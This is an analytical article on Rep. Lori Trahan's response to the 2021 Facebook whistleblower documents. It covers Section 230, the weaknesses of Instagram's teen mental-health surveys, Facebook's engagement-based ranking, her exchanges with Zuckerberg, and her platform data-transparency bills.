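# Lori Trahan on the Frances Haugen disclosures, Meta and Section 230 reform

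## Section 230 and what the Facebook documents showed

Lori Trahan is a Democrat who represents the third district of Massachusetts in the US House of Representatives. In 2021 she sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much internet legislation, and on its Consumer Protection and Commerce Subcommittee. In September of that year the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook research provided by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company. Facebook, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta in late October. Trahan told Hendrix (2021), in *Rep. Lori Trahan responds to WSJ report on Instagram*, that the reporting had not surprised her, and she used it to argue that platforms should have to open their data and algorithms to outsiders. The documents also added to an older argument over Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from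 most lawsuits about what their users post.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 grew out of a libel suit. A user of a bulletin board run by Prodigy, an early online service, accused the Long Island investment firm Stratton Oakmont of crimes, and the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy routinely deleted posts it found offensive, and a New York court reasoned in 1995 that the company had opened itself to liability as a publisher by taking editorial control. The ruling had the odd implication that other services might be safer if they moderated nothing. Congress passed Section 230 the next year. Committee staff set out the law's text and history in a memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Holding Big Tech Accountable”* (2021).

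Section 230(c)(1) provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by someone else. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue its author, but generally not Facebook. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, harassing, excessively violent "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Courts have read (c)(1) broadly, often applying it to a platform's decisions about removing posts and structuring its site. Neither subsection protects content that the platform itself creates. Section 230 also provides no protection from federal criminal law, intellectual property law, or certain laws on electronic privacy and sex trafficking.

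*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a case the staff cited, shows how a suit usually goes. A young man went looking for heroin on a social site called Experience Project. Its software recommended groups to him and emailed him when another user replied. He bought from a dealer he met there, the drug contained fentanyl, and he died. His mother sued the company behind the site, arguing that the recommendations and emails were the company's own conduct. The trial judge dismissed the claims, and in 2019 a federal appeals court agreed, holding that these features were ways of publishing what users had written.

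A platform normally raises Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, when the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim. At that point the plaintiff generally has no right to discovery, the phase in which each side must hand over documents. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee saw a benefit in early dismissal because it spares everyone the expensive part of a lawsuit, but they also wrote that it contributes to the lack of transparency about how platforms operate. Internal research like the research Haugen copied would ordinarily come out in discovery, if at all.

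### Haugen and her disclosures

Haugen studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College and business at Harvard, then worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp, largely on search and recommendation systems. She wrote in her testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalized online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Her turning point came after the 2020 election, when Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the unit that dealt with risks to elections. Facebook says it distributed the unit's work to other teams. Haugen left in May 2021, having secretly copied tens of thousands of pages, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021), the *60 Minutes* broadcast in which she first gave her name.

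Haugen's documents went to the Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3* summarizes the complaints, each of which contrasts Facebook's public statements with its internal findings on subjects that include teenagers' health and the ranking of posts. Under the complaints' legal theory, it is enough to prove that the company misled investors about something material, even without proof that Instagram harmed anyone. NPR (2021) reported that, according to one of her lawyers, the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska had also received documents.

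The Journal's article on Instagram appeared on 14 September and its article on ranking a day later. Facebook published a rebuttal on 26 September, and on 29 September it released two of the slide decks with its own critical notes beside each slide. On 30 September its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told a Senate subcommittee that the research was "not a bombshell". Haugen's interview aired on 3 October, and on 5 October she testified before the same subcommittee. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). She mainly accused Facebook of concealment, telling the senators that almost no one outside the company knew what happened inside it and that changes to Section 230 alone would not fix that.

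Facebook responded within minutes of the hearing by attacking Haugen's standing. Its spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times to not working on the subject in question (Cathey, 2021, *Whistleblower Frances Haugen calls Facebook danger to children and democracy*). Haugen did tell senators several times that she had not worked directly on a topic. That is a good reason to be cautious about her account of what executives wanted, but a poor objection to the documents, which other employees wrote and some of which Facebook had itself just published.

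### What the Instagram research found

The most quoted figure comes from a March 2020 presentation. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that 32% of teen girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook's researchers had put it more bluntly in the headline of a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The headline omits that the finding concerns a third of the girls who already had body image issues, not a third of all teen girls.

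That slide came from a survey of Instagram users in six countries, including the United States, Brazil and India. The survey had 22,410 respondents, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (Marsden, 2021), a psychologist's collection of the leaked slides. Each respondent answered six randomly chosen questions about whether they had had a particular hard experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Those who answered yes at least once then got follow-up questions about only one experience. This design could leave few respondents for any one topic. According to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teen girls across all six countries answered the questions about body image.

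Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), reported in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that 22% of those girls said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, so the March 2020 figure is probably the same result repeated rather than a second study confirming it. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

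The figures on suicide come from a different study, of British and American teenagers, which Facebook's researchers shared internally in October 2019. The researchers interviewed 40 teenagers, recruited because they were struggling, and surveyed about 2,500 others online (2,503 on the slides; 1,296 Americans and 1,309 Britons in Facebook's raw count). Survey respondents reported which of a dozen feelings, including wanting to kill themselves, they had experienced in the past month, and then whether any had started on Instagram. Wells and colleagues reported that, of the teens with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States said these had started on Instagram.

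In its notes on this second deck, Facebook objected to the chart's denominator. The chart left out everyone who had a problem but said that none of their problems began on Instagram, which alone roughly doubled the percentages. Facebook counted 16 respondents, or "about 1%" of everyone surveyed, though 16 out of 2,605 is nearer 0.6%. The right denominator depends on whether the worry is about teenagers in general or those who already have problems, and for a product with millions of teenage users the second group is not small. But 16 answers are too few to support a reliable estimate for either group.

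A second 13% figure is easy to confuse with the British one. Of girls who said they struggled with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 38% told Facebook that Instagram made things better and 49% said it had no impact, which leaves about 13% for whom it made things worse. According to Just Security's summary, Haugen's SEC complaint presented this as 13% of teenage girls on Instagram, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said much the same at the hearing. Facebook could fairly object that the figure covered only girls who had reported these struggles.

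Self-reports show what teenagers believe Instagram does to them. A girl may well be right that the app upsets her, but her report cannot establish that it is the cause. The British and American survey covered only Instagram users, so it had no comparison group, and unhappy teenagers may rate everything in their lives more negatively. One slide about the interviews describes teens as blaming Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted", but the discussion guide had moderators ask how social media could play a negative role for someone with mental health struggles. Marsden called the studies opinion polls and denied that they were a smoking gun. Two Facebook researchers told the Journal that causality was unclear in some of the findings and that some samples were small.

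These limits also weaken Facebook's defense. Raychoudhury emphasized that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Those answers come from the same kind of question and the same unrepresentative sample, so the survey is no better evidence that Instagram helps girls than that it harms them.

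The two decks that Facebook released were only part of the research. Wells and colleagues described five presentations over 18 months, as well as surveys in 2021 that matched tens of thousands of people's answers to Facebook's records of what they saw and for how long. One internal survey, on how users compare their looks with other people's, had 50,590 respondents in ten countries. Complaints about tiny samples don't apply to work on that scale, though questions about cause remain.

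The company also ran at least one experiment, a pilot called Project Daisy that hid the count of "likes", which teenagers had said made them anxious. It found no change in overall well-being. Senior executives still argued for releasing the feature, saying the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts in May 2021.

The evidence that Facebook concealed its research is stronger than the evidence that it harmed young users. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent a six-page letter with no studies attached and said its internal research was proprietary. Its executives preferred to cite work from the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation between social media use and depression. The lead researcher on that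 work, Andrew Przybylski, complained to The Wall Street Journal that people talk about Instagram as if it were a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient".

More evidence has come out since. *Mountains of Evidence*, from After Babel, describes a public catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies drawn from leaks and litigation. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) set out seven lines of evidence and conclude that the harm is large enough to show in whole populations, a far bigger claim than the 2019 slides could support.

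### Ranking and outrage

Facebook uses a ranking algorithm to choose which of thousands of possible posts to show each user, and in what order. It does this largely by predicting from past behavior what the user will respond to. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main scroll of posts, would begin to favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family.

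Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the internal point system behind the phrase. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how closely the people were connected. Comments earned the same points whether people were arguing or having a friendly conversation. Leaving the multipliers aside, a pleasant post with 1,000 likes and no comments would score 1,000 points, while one with 100 likes and 50 significant comments from people arguing would score 1,600.

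Publishers noticed within months. Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had lost some of it, so he was not a neutral source, but Facebook's data scientists came to a similar view. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote. In April 2019 two company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

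Facebook's tests are better evidence than its Instagram surveys because in the tests the company changed the algorithm and observed the result. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change beyond those topics. She told colleagues in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

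Haugen argued that the same logic applies to Instagram. She testified that Facebook's staff had confirmed that its recommendations could lead a user to anorexia content.

Zuckerberg replied on the evening of Haugen's testimony, in a note that ABC News' *Zuckerberg breaks silence, denies Facebook whistleblower's claims* (2021) quotes at length. He wrote that Facebook made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content. Time spent did fall, as the company had predicted. But the memos show a second motive that he left out. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The new formula slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers.

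His argument is strongest against the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, which Haugen had not made. "No one at Facebook is malevolent," she told CBS News; she blamed the incentives. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames the ranking change for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address the test results. In August 2021, before the Journal's series began, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw the feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

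## Trahan's questions to Zuckerberg and her response to the documents, March to November 2021

On 25 March 2021, six months before the Journal's series, Trahan had five minutes to question Zuckerberg at a joint video hearing on extremism and misinformation held by two House Energy and Commerce subcommittees. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Jack Dorsey of Twitter also testified. A week earlier, BuzzFeed News had reported that Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13, who are too young for the existing app. The hearing's official transcript is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023).

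### The hearing of 25 March

Trahan told the witnesses that she wanted to turn the focus back to children. She and her husband had five, aged 6 to 27. She accused Google and Facebook of using apps such as YouTube Kids and Messenger Kids to bring children onto social media too early, with "manipulative design features intended to keep them hooked". She questioned Pichai first, and he acknowledged that YouTube's main app plays another video by default and displays the number of likes.

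She then asked Zuckerberg whether the children's version of Instagram would have endless scroll. He replied that Facebook was still early in designing the app. Trahan asked whether he was unsure or just not sharing, then asked whether the app would include a filter that would give her 10-year-old's face an "unnatural but perfect glow". "I don't know," Zuckerberg said. "I haven't discussed this with the team yet." She told him to expect more questions from her office, "given what we know about Instagram's impact on teen mental health".

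Her last question was one parent to another: what would he say when his children craved their tablet more than time with him? Zuckerberg, whose daughters were 5 and 3, said his family had not reached that point. He turned to Messenger Kids, where he said parents are in control, and said that Facebook had "proven that that can be a good and safe experience". That was one reason the company was considering a children's Instagram. (In the transcript this answer appears under Trahan's name by mistake.)

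Trahan cut in and used the rest of her time for a statement. She said that Zuckerberg was publicly calling for regulation while plotting a "next frontier of growth" that targeted young children. She likened this to the tactics of alcohol and tobacco companies: "Start 'em young and bank on them never leaving". She acknowledged that other members had already made the comparison. Her time ran out before Zuckerberg could respond.

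Trahan had not asked him about Facebook's research. Her later criticism is based on answers he gave earlier to Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's senior Republican. McMorris Rodgers asked whether too much passive screen time harms children's mental health. Zuckerberg said he did not think the research was conclusive. He added that, in the research "we have seen", using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental health benefits", while passive consumption lacked those benefits but "isn't necessarily negative". McMorris Rodgers then asked whether Facebook had done internal research on how its products affected children's mental health. He replied, "I believe the answer is yes," and she did not ask what the research had found.

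### The April letter and Facebook's reply

Trahan followed up on 5 April in a letter with three other Democrats, Senators Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Representative Kathy Castor of Florida. The letter contains 14 questions (Senator Markey's office, 2021). The lawmakers asked Facebook to commit to a children's app without like buttons, follower counts, beauty filters or alerts that prompt users to return. They also challenged Zuckerberg's confidence in Messenger Kids, citing a flaw that had let children enter group chats with people their parents had not approved.

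They wrote that young people with depressive symptoms were almost twice as likely to report using social media "almost constantly", but that this did not necessarily show causation. In their final question, they asked Facebook to describe the research it had "conducted, commissioned, or consulted" on potential harms to children.

Facebook (2021) replied on 26 April that children were already asking their parents to let them join apps, and that a version for them would give parents more options and children less reason to lie about their age. The company promised not to show ads in it and said it had no set timeline. It made no commitment on likes, filters or alerts. On research, it listed universities it worked with, a $1 million pledge and its support for a bill to fund federal studies, but it left out its own surveys of teenagers from 2019 and 2020. Because the company discussed research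 on "children and teens" in the same reply, it would have a weak case for arguing that the question did not cover teenagers.

In May the four lawmakers urged Facebook to abandon the plan, saying in a joint statement quoted by Interaksyon that the company had "forfeited the benefit of the doubt". According to NPR, 44 state attorneys general also called on Facebook to drop the plan.

### The September letter and interview

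On 15 September, the day after the Journal's article on Instagram, Trahan, Markey and Castor wrote to Zuckerberg again. Their letter, also released by Senator Markey's office (2021), gave him until 6 October to answer six questions. They asked whether and when he had "personally reviewed" the research on young users' mental health and, if he had not, which senior staff had. They also demanded copies of all Facebook's internal research on the subject and any outside research it had commissioned or obtained, the date this work began, and an end to the plans for a children's Instagram.

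The lawmakers were less careful than they had been in April. They wrote that Instagram worsens body image problems for one in three teen girls, though the finding covered only girls who already had such problems. They also quoted Zuckerberg's March testimony about research "we have seen" as "[I have] seen", using brackets to mark the change. He had said "I have seen" moments earlier, in an answer that McMorris Rodgers interrupted, so the change had some basis. But it turned a remark about what the company had seen into one about what he had seen, which was what the lawmakers were asking him about.

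In the interview with Hendrix on 17 September, Trahan called Zuckerberg's testimony about benefits "a hollow talking point". She said Facebook's research showed that "he knew- or at least he should have known" that the opposite was true. She called Facebook "notorious for cherry picking" the internal research it released and said the company had lost its credibility. She argued that outsiders therefore needed the data, and promoted her Social Media DATA Act as the way to get it to them. She acknowledged that she had seen only the published material, not what the whistleblower had given Congress. She wanted Zuckerberg to testify again if Facebook's reply fell short.

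Facebook does not appear to have published a reply to the September letter, but two of its later actions addressed parts of it. On 27 September it paused work on the children's Instagram. Two days later it gave Congress the two annotated research decks, far less than the complete set the lawmakers had demanded. Neither action addressed the question about what Zuckerberg had read.

In a joint statement reported by CBS News, Trahan, Markey, Blumenthal and Castor welcomed the pause but called it "insufficient" and told Facebook to abandon the project completely.

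After Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, Jan Schakowsky, the chair of Trahan's subcommittee, said in a statement that the documents revealed that Facebook "has known for years that its products cause harm and has done nothing" (Representative Schakowsky's office's *Schakowsky Statement on Facebook Whistleblower Testimony* (2021)). A comparable statement by Trahan on the testimony is hard to find. In the September interview, before Haugen had publicly identified herself, Trahan had praised the "courageous employees" who exposed the research.

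### What Zuckerberg said and what he knew

Trahan was right that Facebook had research pointing to harm, but "the exact opposite" of a benefit overstates the findings. The company's survey was weak evidence either way, though its favorable answers gave Zuckerberg some basis for saying that social apps "can" have benefits.

Zuckerberg's statement was also narrower than Trahan made it sound. He had attributed the benefits to connecting with other people and said that passive use lacked them. Teenagers who feel worse after comparing themselves with other people's photos are mostly describing passive use. The weaker part of his testimony is therefore his assurance that passive use "isn't necessarily negative", though the word "necessarily" makes even that hard to call false. Neither Trahan nor the letter quoted it.

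It is fairer to say that Zuckerberg admitted internal research existed but volunteered only its favorable findings. A group of senators took a harsher view in a 2023 letter, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg*. They cited the same testimony as an example of "non-responsive or misleading information".

The Journal reported that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited the Instagram research, so he probably knew something about it before he testified. That does not establish whether he saw the unfavorable findings, which others he saw, or what he made of them. Trahan's fallback, that he "should have known", is much easier to defend because he ran the company and was about to answer Congress's questions about it.

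A jury might have learned more from Zuckerberg. Four states took Meta to trial in August 2026, alleging that it had lied to the public about the risks to children (Ruwitch, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). Zuckerberg was due to testify, but a settlement ended the trial first (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

Selective disclosure is the best supported of Trahan's charges. The April reply supports it, and so does Facebook's answer to senators who wrote to the company in August 2021. They had asked whether its research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children or teenagers. Facebook answered that it was "not aware of a consensus" about how much screen time is too much, which did not address the question. Blumenthal read out the question and answer at the Senate hearing on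 30 September, transcribed by Rev (2021), and called the response "simply untrue". "Evasive" would be more accurate, though evading the question is still serious.

A similar dispute over advertising arose in November. Facebook had announced in July that advertisers could target teenagers only by age, gender and location, and Antigone Davis, its head of safety, repeated this to the Senate. Trahan, Markey and Castor then wrote to Zuckerberg about new research suggesting that the company's own software still used teenagers' browsing history to decide which ads they saw. *Senator Markey and Reps Trahan, Castor Press Facebook* (2021), from Senator Markey's office, summarizes their complaint. If the research was right, Davis's statement could be accurate about the choices open to advertisers and still mislead parents.

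All this supports Trahan's conclusion that nobody should have to rely on Facebook's account of itself. The leak calls for the same caution, because Haugen chose what to copy and journalists chose what to print. Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, complained that the Journal had reported that 14% of American boys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves but left out the 50% who said it made them feel better. Independent access to the data would let others check the leak and the reporting as well as the company's claims.

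### The tobacco comparison

Trahan used the tobacco comparison in March to talk about recruiting customers young, and in September to talk about concealment: "They have the research, they know the problems on their platforms". She added that Facebook could fix those problems but was "simply choosing not to". Haugen told senators in October that Facebook needed regulation much as tobacco had, and many of them took up the comparison, according to LAist's *Ex-Facebook employee Frances Haugen testifies before Senate panel*.

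The point about recruitment has some force, because Facebook did want a product for children under 13, and a promise of no ads does not remove the commercial motive if those children later move to the main app. Zuckerberg denied at the March hearing that he gave the Instagram or News Feed teams goals for increasing the time people spent. Facebook also had a reasonable argument that children were already lying about their age to get onto Instagram and might be safer in an app their parents controlled. Trahan and her colleagues had answered in April that Facebook should work directly on keeping those children off Instagram.

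The tobacco comparison fits Facebook's concealment better than it fits the science. Cigarettes are known to cause cancer, but Facebook's surveys could not establish Instagram's effects. Raychoudhury cited a finding that eight in ten American teenagers surveyed said Instagram made them feel better about themselves or had no effect.

Raychoudhury denied that Facebook had hidden anything, saying it had publicly discussed the good and bad sides of social media for more than a decade. She pointed to a Pew survey in which 81% of teenagers said social media helped them connect and 43% said they felt pressure to post things that made them look good. The survey shows that the general problem was publicly known, but it does not explain why Facebook withheld its own findings when senators asked for them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, compared social media to cars, which kill people but, in his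 view, do far more good than harm.

A writer for Reason argued that there was "scant evidence" that Instagram was worse for teenagers than other social media. Andrew Przybylski objected to talk of Instagram as a drug, which also counts against the comparison. But he was complaining about the lack of data, which supports Trahan's demand for data.

Her claim that Facebook could fix the problems and chose not to is weakest on teenagers' mental health. She blamed like counts, among other features, but hiding them had made no difference in Project Daisy. The claim is stronger for the ranking algorithm, which she also discussed with Hendrix. She went too far in saying that Facebook had "knowingly designed" its platform to undermine informed debate, since the outrage was a side effect of chasing engagement. But according to Stepanov's 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a known fix if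 it reduced engagement too much.

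## Trahan's bills to open platform data and algorithms, May 2021 onward

Trahan already had a transparency bill pending when the Facebook documents came out. She and Castor had introduced the Social Media DATA Act on 20 May 2021, almost four months before the Journal's series. The bill would have forced companies to hand over data only about advertising, though its name suggests a general right to platform data.

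### The Social Media DATA Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Social Media Disclosure And Transparency of Advertisements Act of 2021* (2021) applied to consumer-facing websites and apps that sold advertising and had more than 100 million monthly users for most of the previous year. The bill gave the FTC 180 days to write rules requiring each of these platforms to keep a searchable library of ads from every advertiser that spent $500 or more in a year. For each ad, researchers could look up its content, cost, dates and number of views, and what the advertiser had optimized it for, such as clicks or reach. They could also compare the audience the advertiser had targeted with the people who saw the ad, broken down by age, gender, race, location, politics and interests.

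Platforms would have had to report only what they already collected in the ordinary course of business. Only the FTC and people doing noncommercial research with a college or university would have had access, so a newspaper investigating scam ads on its own would not have qualified.

For everything other than ads, the bill proposed a working group of researchers, civil rights advocates and company representatives. The FTC would hire two or three privacy and technology experts to bring the group together. Within a year, the FTC would publish best practices and a code of conduct for research using platform data. The group would advise Congress on when platforms should have to share data, whether they needed legal protection for doing so, and how to punish researchers who tried to identify people. It could consider information about ranking and about companies' internal experiments. The budget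 was $2 million a year for two years.

Trahan told Hendrix that the bill would "create the conditions" for platforms to share raw data and internal studies. It would have done so only by producing guidance, and nothing in it would have compelled Facebook to release its Instagram surveys. Rebekah Tromble, who directed a research institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, called the bill "a great first step", according to Tech Policy Press' *Social Media DATA Act Proposed*.

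### Facebook and the New York University researchers

A dispute that August showed why researchers wanted legal backing. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU), studied political advertising on Facebook using a browser extension that collected the ads shown to volunteers who installed it. On 3 August Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021), the company said it did so because the project had scraped data without authorization, and that it was acting "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

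That order resulted from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer harvested Facebook users' data in the name of research. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, as its spokesman Andy Stone noted in a tweet reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*.

Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the FTC's order had required the ban (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). Levine added that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook had meanwhile told Wired that the researchers had broken Facebook's own privacy terms, written in response to the order, rather than the order itself (ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*).

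Without the order, Facebook's privacy argument was weak. Facebook objected that the extension collected data from users who had not consented, but Tech Policy Press replied that these "users" were advertisers, whose ads were public. The Knight Institute quoted Seth Berlin, a lawyer for the researchers, as saying that the volunteers stayed anonymous and that the project collected no private user information. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had good reason not to trust everyone who claimed to be doing research, but that was a reason to vet researchers, which is roughly what Trahan's code of conduct was meant to help with.

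Facebook's critics suspected another motive. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League told Trahan's subcommittee that Facebook had removed Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, hours after realizing that her team was studying its role before the January 6 attack on the Capitol (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, 2024). The timing looks bad, but the dispute probably did not begin with that study, since Clark wrote that Facebook had been negotiating with NYU for months.

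In her interview with Hendrix, Trahan replied that the privacy argument "falls flat" for advertising data that describes users only in aggregate. This is a good defense of her ad library, which would not list individual users. It fits the NYU project less well, because the extension gathered ads from individual people's screens. A better defense of that project is that those people had agreed to it. Her bill would not have saved the project's accounts, since it gave no protection to researchers who collected data themselves.

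### The hearing of 9 December 2021

The subcommittee took up the Social Media DATA Act and six other bills on 9 December, eight days after a hearing on changing Section 230. Trahan first asked Josh Golin, who ran the children's advocacy group Fairplay, why advertising based on tracking was particularly harmful to teenagers. Golin said it let companies exploit their insecurities. For example, a girl who showed an interest in dieting would get ads for slimming products and dangerous exercise routines. He also said advertisers "know everything about that child", including every website she had visited. That was an overstatement, since the platform usually holds the detailed profile and the advertiser only chooses the kind of person to reach.

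Trahan then asked Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies, why researchers needed to see all ads and not just political ones. Maréchal answered that nobody could reliably separate political ads from the rest, and gave the example of an oil company's ad about green energy. She added that a housing ad that Black users never saw could be discriminatory without being political.

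Trahan then asked why her bill should let researchers know who saw an ad as well as whom the advertiser had targeted. Maréchal said that if the two groups differed, the platform was probably either cheating the advertiser or narrowing the audience beyond what the advertiser had asked for, often in discriminatory ways.

Comparing an ad's target with its actual audience could reveal a skew that a library listing only the target would hide. In a hypothetical case, a company selling weight-loss tea targets one million people aged 13 to 34 who are interested in fitness, and 100,000 of them are under 18. The ad reaches 50,000 people, of whom 15,000 are under 18. Minors make up 10% of the target but 30% of the actual audience, although the company never asked to favor them.

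The gap would be a reason to investigate, but it could have causes other than the two Maréchal gave. Perhaps the teenagers spent more time on the app that week, or other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching adults. If the tea company had asked for clicks and teenagers clicked more, the software would have shown the ad to more of them. The library would show that the company had asked for clicks, but not the software's predictions or the rival bids. The bill did require platforms to calculate both audiences' demographics by the same method. Otherwise the gap might come from two different ways of guessing people's ages.

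Trahan said she had begun posting her own political ads on her website with all the data her bill would require, and she invited other members to join her. She closed by quoting Haugen, who had said the previous week that researchers had "begged and begged and begged" for very basic data. Trahan said they would never get it unless Congress acted.

Republicans on the subcommittee wanted a national privacy law first. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, their senior member, hoped the bills were "a precursor, and not a substitute" for one. McMorris Rodgers warned that separate bills would create conflicting rules, which large companies could handle more easily than small ones. Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave the Republicans some support, testifying that the FTC had no general privacy standards to enforce and had to decide after the fact whether a company had been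 unfair or deceptive. All six witnesses told Bilirakis they would support one national law, though Maréchal insisted that it be strong and Greenblatt wanted to know more.

They had a point about the tracking Golin described, which a privacy law could restrict directly. But such a law would not necessarily let researchers find out who saw an ad or why a post rose to the top of a feed. The worry about small businesses also has little to do with a bill that applied only to platforms with more than 100 million users.

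The same hearing covered the FTC Whistleblower Act, which Schakowsky and Trahan had introduced the week before. It would protect current and former employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing to the FTC and give them an incentive to report it. Maréchal said that Haugen had relied on the law protecting people who report to the SEC, and that this was why so many of her disclosures concerned matters the SEC handles.

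### The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act

Trahan said at the hearing that she was drafting a bill to create a new FTC bureau. She introduced it, as DSOSA, on 18 February 2022 with two other Democrats, Adam Schiff of California and Sean Casten of Illinois. It was much larger in scale than her first bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022) provided for a bureau of at least 500 staff, including 80 technologists, 80 experts in fields such as psychology and child development, and 15 constitutional lawyers. The bill authorized $500 million a year, more than the FTC's whole budget at the time, though Congress would have had to appropriate the money. Trahan called it "a shot of expertise in the arms of enforcers and legislators alike" (Office of Rep. Sean Casten's *Casten, Trahan, Schiff Unveil Comprehensive Online Transparency Legislation*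 (2022)).

The bill would require platforms with at least 66 million monthly users in the United States to assess the risks of their services every year and report to the FTC on what they were doing about them. The risks include discrimination, illegal content and some kinds of harm to minors, public health and elections. An independent auditor would give an opinion on whether the company had described every relevant risk it knew about, and a misleading omission would itself break the law. Facebook would have risked a penalty if it had answered the FTC as evasively as it answered the senators in August 2021.

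The public would not have seen these reports, because the bill exempted them from freedom of information requests. Instead, the FTC would have published its own annual report on the risks. The timetable was odd because the FTC had to write the rules for audits within a year, but had 18 months to write the rules for the reports that auditors were supposed to check.

Researchers would have gotten access through a new office at the FTC. They would have had to belong to an approved university or nonprofit and renew their certification every year. The FTC would have decided what platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users had to give them and what was optional. It would have had to consider a long list that included data on who saw which content, records of moderation decisions and "detailed information related to the algorithms". Because the FTC would have had to consider these items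 but not require them, the value of this part would have depended heavily on the agency's decisions.

The bill was firmer in two areas. It required the largest platforms to provide an ad library, including a public version, and a searchable stream of their most widely seen public posts. It also let certified researchers collect data through a browser extension if users gave informed consent, and barred platforms from retaliating. That would have covered the NYU project if the FTC had certified its researchers.

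Privacy was a more serious objection to this bill than to the ad library. The bill required platforms to remove identifying details from private posts, health and biometric information, and data about children under 13. People with private profiles could opt out, researchers had to promise not to identify anyone, and government bodies could not force them to hand over the data. Even so, researchers can sometimes identify people in a detailed dataset without names, and users with public profiles would have had no right to opt out.

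To protect trade secrets, the FTC would consider when to review research before publication. Companies would have welcomed such review, but a platform could try to pass off an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, and a federal agency would have some say over what academics published.

The bill would give users at least six months to appeal when a platform removed their posts or accounts. They would receive reasons, and in most cases software alone could not make the decision. Users could not appeal when the ranking algorithm demoted their posts. The bill would also protect employees, contractors and certified researchers who reported violations to a federal agency or Congress, with reinstatement and back pay as possible remedies for employees. It would not protect people who gave documents to a newspaper, as Haugen had also done.

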